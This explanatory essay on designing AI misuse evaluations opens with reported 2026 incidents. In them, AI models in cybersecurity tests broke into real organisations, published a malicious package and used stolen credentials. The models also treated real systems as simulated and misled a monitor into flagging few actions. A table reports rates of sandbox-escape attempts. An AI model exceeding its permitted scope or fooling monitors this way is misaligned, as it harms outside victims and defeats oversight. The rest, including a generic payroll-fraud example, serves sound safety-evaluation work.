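In 2026 several AI models broke into real organisations' systems while taking cybersecurity tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. It describes what it found among 141,006 test runs in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

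The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one case, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems.

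Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN and The Indian Express.

None of the eight pathways in the February report has a test as the source of harm. The list covered only routes to catastrophe, and these incidents were much less serious, so the omission doesn't show that the list failed. Anthropic's admission that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents is better evidence of a gap. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits.

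The behaviour was not entirely new, since Anthropic had already seen models take reckless actions and explain away inconvenient evidence. But it had not tested what would happen when such a model was put in a badly isolated test. STPA could have raised the question if the analyst had drawn the test set-up as part of the system, though this is much easier to see with hindsight. Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about internet access, and in STPA's fourth step the analyst looks for mistaken beliefs of this kind.

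Anthropic said that the incidents must change how it models threats, because a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

These incidents strongly support incident reporting, because the victims could not have reported the break-ins themselves. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed them. The fourth incident happened in January and went undiscovered for about seven months. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken longer to look.

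Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. In capture–recapture estimation, complete overlap between two searches suggests that nothing is missing if the searches are independent. These searches were not, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like and used Claude to review the transcripts that the wider search had flagged.

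Claude can miss the same problems as the model it is checking. In a separate test, one of Anthropic's Claude-based monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the malicious package case, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Turning an incident into a test

After an incident, evaluators can easily write a new scenario that is just as narrow as the old ones. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, which would suggest that fixing the network was enough. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked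 until the evidence was unambiguous.

Another incident shows why a test about misconfigured networks would be too narrow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so checking for accidental connections would not have prevented the harm.

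Anthropic built several new scenarios. In one, the only solution to a hacking challenge lay outside the permitted area. Another used ordinary software and data tasks that a model could not finish without testing the limits of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking challenge | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
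| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Someone who had run only the second test would have thought that Mythos 5.1 behaved almost perfectly and that Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse than Mythos 5. The exact rates deserve caution, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the hacking challenge, the models also caused severe harm only when they correctly believed that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in real use.

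## How should evaluators decide how specific to be?

Evaluators have to turn some of the attack routes they find into tests, and every test fixes details that an attacker could change. The best approach is therefore to write each threat scenario at several levels of detail. The broad levels describe the harm and the attacker, and the narrow ones give results that other people can reproduce.

Engineers who test driverless cars reached a similar answer. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) found that scenarios have to meet contradictory requirements at different stages of development. Experts discussing hazards need a description in words, such as a car following a truck round a bend on a two-lane motorway. Engineers writing requirements need ranges of speeds and distances, and tests need exact values to be repeatable.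 Menzel and colleagues kept all three levels and showed how to turn each into the next. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) describes a fourth level, between the words and the ranges, which other researchers added so that computers could read the descriptions.

### The payroll scenario at four levels

In the table below, a dangerous result is one that counts against the model. The figures are invented.

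| Level | Payroll version | What evaluators can test | Dangerous result | Change of plan that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | Someone diverts a company's wages with the model's help | Very little, though testers can explore freely | Unclear, because the scenario sets no attacker and no amount of help | Stealing something other than wages |
| Actor and harm | An amateur outsider with two weeks and $500 diverts wages by any means | Whether amateurs succeed more often with the model against an invented company | Their success rate rises by at least 5 percentage points | A skilled gang or a payroll manager does it instead |
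| Route | The outsider asks HR, in an employee's name, to change the bank details | Whether HR staff in an exercise accept requests written with the model | Staff accept clearly more of them than of requests written without it | The outsider steals sign-in details |
| Exact test item | The model writes one English email to HR at an invented company | Whether the model writes it, and how reviewers rate it | Reviewers find it convincing | The outsider phones HR or writes in Hindi |

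Tests lower in the table take fewer resources to run and are easier to repeat, but they are also easier to escape. A change of plan that escapes the test at one level also escapes the tests at every level below it.

The second level is the best place to state the claim evaluators want to prove or disprove. A claim at this level is specific enough to define a dangerous result, and it still applies if the attacker changes method. Trials at this level are expensive, so most of the evidence will come from the two levels below.

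Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends scenarios that name the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. This is close to the third level and works well for hacking, but an evaluator who had to name a software vulnerability at the start might never include the fake request to HR. The report also advises companies to start with the most severe outcomes and look for bottlenecks at every stage, which makes that omission less likely.

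### Start with the decision and the attacker

Before writing a scenario, evaluators need to know what decision the result will inform. Gekker and colleagues make this the first step because it shows which details evaluators can safely specify. For example, an authority responsible only for a region without nuclear plants doesn't need a nuclear scenario. An amateur outsider is a relevant attacker if a developer plans to release a model to the public, but a dishonest bank employee is more relevant if it plans to offer the model only to banks.

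Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test, because disagreements are much more damaging after the results come in. Experts should be able to measure the threshold, connect it to the threat and agree on whether a model has crossed it. "A rise of 5 percentage points in the amateur's success rate" meets these requirements much better than "meaningful help".

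*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a useful way to describe the attacker. It compares the attacker's resources to a ladder, and the point at which a harm becomes feasible to a gate the ladder must reach. Every attacker already has some rungs, such as money, skills or access, and AI can add others. Evaluators should measure how far the attacker still has to climb. A harm with a higher gate is harder to cause, but not necessarily worse.

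CSIS lists six things to report. For the payroll case, they might look like this:

1. **The harm and its threshold:** at least one employee's wages reach an account that the outsider controls.
2. **The attacker and their existing resources:** an amateur with two weeks, $500 and the internet.
3. **The bottleneck that the model weakens:** writing to HR convincingly in someone else's name.
4. **The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required skill:** 8 successes in 100 attempts instead of 2.
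5. **The obstacles that remain:** HR may phone the employee to check, and the outsider still has to move the money.
6. **Any help to defenders:** HR could use the same model to spot fake requests.

The fifth item is especially valuable because it stops readers from treating a convincing email as a completed theft. A ladder describes only one route, but an outsider with several will use the easiest, so evaluators should fill in the list for each main route.

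Evaluators should also consider more than one kind of attacker. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can achieve with and without the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's cyber report, company frameworks mostly focus on attackers with little skill and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled ones, who may be able to do the most harm.

### Fix the harm and vary the means

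Holding some details constant makes results comparable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that gave all participants in the same field the same attacker, target, budget and minimum level of harm. Differences between their plans therefore couldn't come from differences in the task. The nuclear scenario used a different attacker with ten times the budget, so comparisons between nuclear and the other fields are less direct.

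Evaluators testing payroll attacks can keep the harm, the outside attacker and the budget fixed, then vary the attacker's method. They might list three means (stealing sign-in details, writing to HR and bribing an employee), three ways of making contact, ten languages and four sizes of company. That gives 3 × 3 × 10 × 4 = 360 variants. They can remove any that make no sense and draw a random sample from the rest. Attacks that exploit software flaws would need separate tests, because language and contact method hardly matter for them.

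Driverless-car engineers also use ranges. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) concludes that they first wrote exact scenarios for simulations, then added ranges so that they could sample many exact scenarios from one description. Choosing values at regular intervals works less well than a good search. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites evidence that such a grid can miss situations more dangerous than any it includes. It is therefore worth adding some extreme cases by hand, such as a company so small that the owner does the payroll.

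Military planners also had to broaden their scenarios. A National Academies volume describes a move away from planning around single named wars, because a scenario such as Iraq against Kuwait has infinitely many variations. RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning* describes testing a plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. Evaluators could do this with little effort for the payroll attack tree by varying the guessed probabilities and seeing how often the conclusion changes. This can show which guess most needs a real test, but it can't reveal a route missing from the tree.

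Evaluators who vary the means should also vary the kind of test. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends open-ended, multi-step tasks spread across the stages of an attack, so that measurement isn't "myopically focused on one class of threats". In the payroll case, at least a few testers should get the whole task and choose their own means.

### What do thirty failures prove?

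Suppose evaluators draw 30 variants at random and test each once, and the outsider fails every time. If the average success rate across all the variants is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), which is about 9.5%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average success rate is at most 9.5%.

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation, which here is 10%. Evaluators would need about 300 failures and no successes to bring the limit down to 1%.

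The calculation works only if the evaluators drew the variants at random from the set they want to make a claim about. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because another draw would have produced different questions. If evaluators pick 30 English emails by hand, they can describe the results for those emails, but the 9.5% limit doesn't apply to anything else.

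The limit is also much weaker for each means separately. If ten of the 30 variants use each of the three means, ten failures show only that the average success rate for that means is at most about 26%. The outsider can choose the best of the three, so evaluators need all three limits to hold. The chance that at least one limit is wrong is no more than the sum of their individual chances of being wrong. To keep that sum to 5%, evaluators can allow each limit only a third of it, which raises each limit from about 26% to about 34%. To get all three down to 9.5%, they would need 41 failures for each means, or 123 in total.

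### Why an attacker can do better than the average

A variant can work every time even when the average success rate is low. Suppose there are thousands of variants, of which 5% always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is 5%, and an evaluator who tests 30 variants at random has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of missing every one that works. An outsider who finds a working variant, or hears about it from another criminal, will succeed every time.

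*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for how likely such rare cases are to turn up. If a share F of requests carries no more than a chosen level of risk, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. When F is 99% and n is 100, the chance is 63%. A developer that expects millions of requests should therefore care far more about the riskiest few than about the average.

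In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how risky the riskiest requests will be in a much larger set than the one they test. For each request tested, they estimate the chance that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it gave none in the test. They then look at how the highest of these chances rise as the number of requests grows, and extend the trend. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

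This is impressive for such a small sample, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt, so evaluators can't use thirty emails to HR to predict what will happen when the outsider starts phoning instead.

Evaluators therefore need a deliberate search as well as a random sample. After 30 failures, they could give the ones that came closest to working to a fraud investigator, who would spend a few days trying to improve them. If an improved version works, the evaluators have found a real danger. They shouldn't add that success to the random sample, though, because the investigator was looking for it and including it would bias the average.

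### More variants or more tries?

With 300 tests, evaluators could try 300 variants of a scenario once each or 30 variants ten times each. Testing more variants gives a better estimate of the average success rate across variants, but repeating each test makes it easier to notice a variant that works only some of the time. If a variant succeeds on 20% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 20% with one try and 89% with ten.

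The right balance between adding new questions and repeating existing ones depends on where the results vary. In a NIST example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions. On word problems about tables, most of the variation was between questions, so evaluators would learn more from new questions. On logic questions, the models answered the same question less consistently across attempts, so repeats were more useful.

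For many tests, adding new questions is probably better than repeating the same ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on a general-knowledge test. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget mainly for more questions. This may not hold for dangerous tasks, so evaluators should run a small pilot before applying it to payroll fraud.

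Evaluators can also adjust the balance more carefully. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates a result's uncertainty from disagreement between repeated runs. On a coding test, this method gave narrower ranges than simple random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median range was 30.6% narrower for the same number of outputs. This saves money, but a narrower range around the average doesn't limit how far the best variant can be from that average.

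### Test a step that many routes share

If evaluators can't test every route, they can look for a step that most routes need. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment, the second of three kinds. The first, a relative assessment, compares a new model with an older one whose risk is already known, and can take a few days. If the result isn't convincing enough, evaluators test a bottleneck, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. If the model gets past every bottleneck they can identify, they may simulate a large part of the attack.

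In the payroll tree, every route ends with moving the money out. Evaluators could ask fraud investigators how often amateurs fail at that step, then use transfers between invented accounts to test whether a version of the model with few safety restrictions changes that failure rate.

It is difficult to decide what level of performance should count as dangerous. The Forum suggests that if novices using the model perform far below experts, evaluators can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that the danger starts only near expert level. That may be reasonable for a difficult laboratory procedure, but it would be a bad assumption for a fake request to HR, which only has to fool one busy person.

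The Forum also warns that attackers may combine models. Suppose the outsider completes the HR step 80% of the time and moves the money 10% of the time with one model, but completes the HR step 10% of the time and moves the money 60% of the time with another. If the steps are independent, the outsider succeeds 8% of the time with the first model and 6% with the second, but 48% of the time when using the first for the HR step and the second to move the money. Evaluators should therefore let testers use other widely available models alongside the one under test.

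New tools can remove a bottleneck too. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for better techniques, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. Testing only a shared step can also miss help the model gives at other steps, so a bottleneck test works best alongside at least one trial of a complete attack.

### State the assumptions and the gaps

A negative result is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should make developers publish these assumptions and defend them to outside experts. For an existing model, the three main assumptions are that the threat scenarios are complete, the proxy tasks are valid and the tests make full use of the model's abilities. These resemble the first three steps of the AI safety case.

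A proxy task can rule out a threat only if anyone who fails it would also fail the dangerous task. An outsider who can't write a convincing English email might still deceive HR by phone, so failing the email task rules out very little. Moving the stolen money is a much better proxy, because the outsider would have to do it either way, unless they could sell their access to someone else.

Barnett and Thiergart think nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests without good reasons for the assumptions behind them. They also want regulators to be able to stop development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. That would be a drastic rule, since they say many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well. Requiring developers to publish their assumptions would be useful even if regulators couldn't stop development.

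An honest report of the payroll result could be two sentences long: "The outsider failed on 30 random variants covering HR requests, fake sign-in pages and bribery. We did not test software flaws, skilled gangs or other models used alongside this one." Readers could then see that the result provides no reassurance about software flaws.

*FUSE* shows that this is practical. It excludes, among other things, tampering with a model's training data, attacks through its tools, non-text output such as images, and long tasks that an AI agent carries out alone. These are large gaps, but readers who know about them are less likely to mistake a low score for general safety.

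### Publish the recipe and hide the items

Developers can train for a test they have seen, so evaluators should keep some variants private. NIST is doing this on a larger scale. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a programme announced in July 2026 will test models on data their developers can't access. Outside researchers can contribute data and tasks.

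But if evaluators keep everything private, nobody outside can notice a missing route. Payroll evaluators could publish the harm, the attacker, the list of means and the ten languages, but not the 30 variants they drew. A fraud investigator could then point out that the list omits phone calls, while a developer still wouldn't know which requests to prepare for.

Random changes help only if they matter to the task. Gekker and colleagues warn that a model may recognize variation as superficial. Thirty emails that differ only in the employee's name give barely more information than one. Evaluators should also replace private variants after a few uses, because a developer who sees enough results may work out what the variants contain.

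When a scenario involves weapons, even the list of means could help an attacker. Barnett and Thiergart exempt assumptions from publication if they would alert attackers to new threats, and CSIS would have developers disclose enough for an audit without giving instructions. Only vetted reviewers would see this list, as with the techniques in a biology table. Fewer people could then spot what is missing, so the reviewers should come from several fields.

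### Decide in advance what will force a revision

A well-chosen scenario can become too narrow when the world changes. METR's (2025) example of a company framework based on the EU Code of Practice includes events that trigger a reassessment. CSIS recommends retesting after material changes in a model's performance, and the Frontier Model Forum wants assumptions as well as tests to be updated using incident reports and new security research.

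It helps to decide which level each event will reopen. In the payroll case, the list might be:

- If the developer releases the model to many more people, review the attackers.
- If investigators confirm a theft by an unlisted method, add a route and draw new variants.
- If the model gains a new ability, such as making phone calls, review every route that involves contacting someone.
- If amateurs start to pass the bottleneck test, simulate a whole attack.
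- If six months pass without any of these events, repeat the search for missing routes anyway.

The last trigger is necessary because the others depend on someone noticing a change. Six months is only an example, and a developer that releases a new model every few weeks may need a shorter interval.

### What broad scenarios cost

Broad scenarios can make ordinary abilities look dangerous. Any model that writes good business emails could help someone deceive HR, so nearly every model would fail a test that counted all such help. Gekker and colleagues point out that an overly strict test can lead to unnecessary restrictions, and that people may then ignore its results when a real danger appears. Comparing an outsider's success with and without the model avoids much of this problem.

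More tests also produce more false alarms. If evaluators run 20 independent tests on a harmless model and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one. They could require a second test on new variants before treating an alarm as real, which would cut the chance of a confirmed false alarm to about 5%. But if each test detects a real danger 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

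The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to investigate too many models, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an extra test. This preference is right when an alarm leads only to more testing. But a company that blocks a release after every first alarm would have a strong reason to run fewer tests.

### The case for a short list of the worst dangers

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluators should first test for abilities that could help cause pandemics or similar disasters. They say nobody can test a model for every possible accident or misuse in biology, and that trying to do so would lead to restrictions that slow valuable research and preparation for disease outbreaks.

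The proposal by Pannu and colleagues is narrow about harm but fairly broad about means. They prefer to test general abilities that many different attacks would need, which is close to testing shared bottlenecks. They reject tests built around specific pathogens or threat scenarios, because lists of pathogens create clear rules but can give a false sense of security. They also cite an earlier expert panel that thought it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology.

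Someone still has to turn those abilities into tests. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that this requires standard tasks, measurements and thresholds, and these details can again become too narrow. A short list of abilities removes the need to guess the attacker's whole plan, but evaluators still have to vary the tasks.

Evaluators should test a short list of specific threats first when the harm could be enormous and irreversible, specialists already understand which abilities matter, and there isn't time to test everything. They should consider whether the harm can be reversed as well as its expected cost. A disaster that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $3 trillion has an expected cost of $3 billion a year, the same as the reported losses from business email compromise in 2025. But companies can learn from this year's fraud and improve their defences, whereas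 a pandemic may kill millions before anyone can correct the mistake.

A short list of exceptional abilities is a worse guide to payroll fraud. The damage there comes from many small thefts, and the most useful abilities are ordinary ones, such as writing a believable email, which the list would probably miss. A short list would also be a poor choice in a new field where experts don't yet know which abilities matter.

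### When to narrow and when to broaden

| Situation | Choice | What to do in the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two models | Narrow | Give both the same private variants and the same number of tries |
| Measuring a danger that testers have already found | Narrow | Repeat the successful HR request to see how often it works |
| Checking that a safeguard fixes a known problem | Both | Repeat the original request, then try new wording, languages and means |
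| Claiming that the model gives no meaningful help | Broaden | Fix the amateur and the theft, but allow any means |
| Experts agree that nearly every route needs the same step | Both | Test moving the money, then run a few complete attacks |
| The model gets new tools or many more users | Broaden | Review the attackers and routes before reusing old tests |
| The harm is irreversible and there is little time | Both | Put payroll fraud aside at first and test a short list of catastrophic abilities in varied ways |
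| Deciding whether to release the model | Both | Combine random variants, a deliberate search for the best one and a list of what nobody tested |
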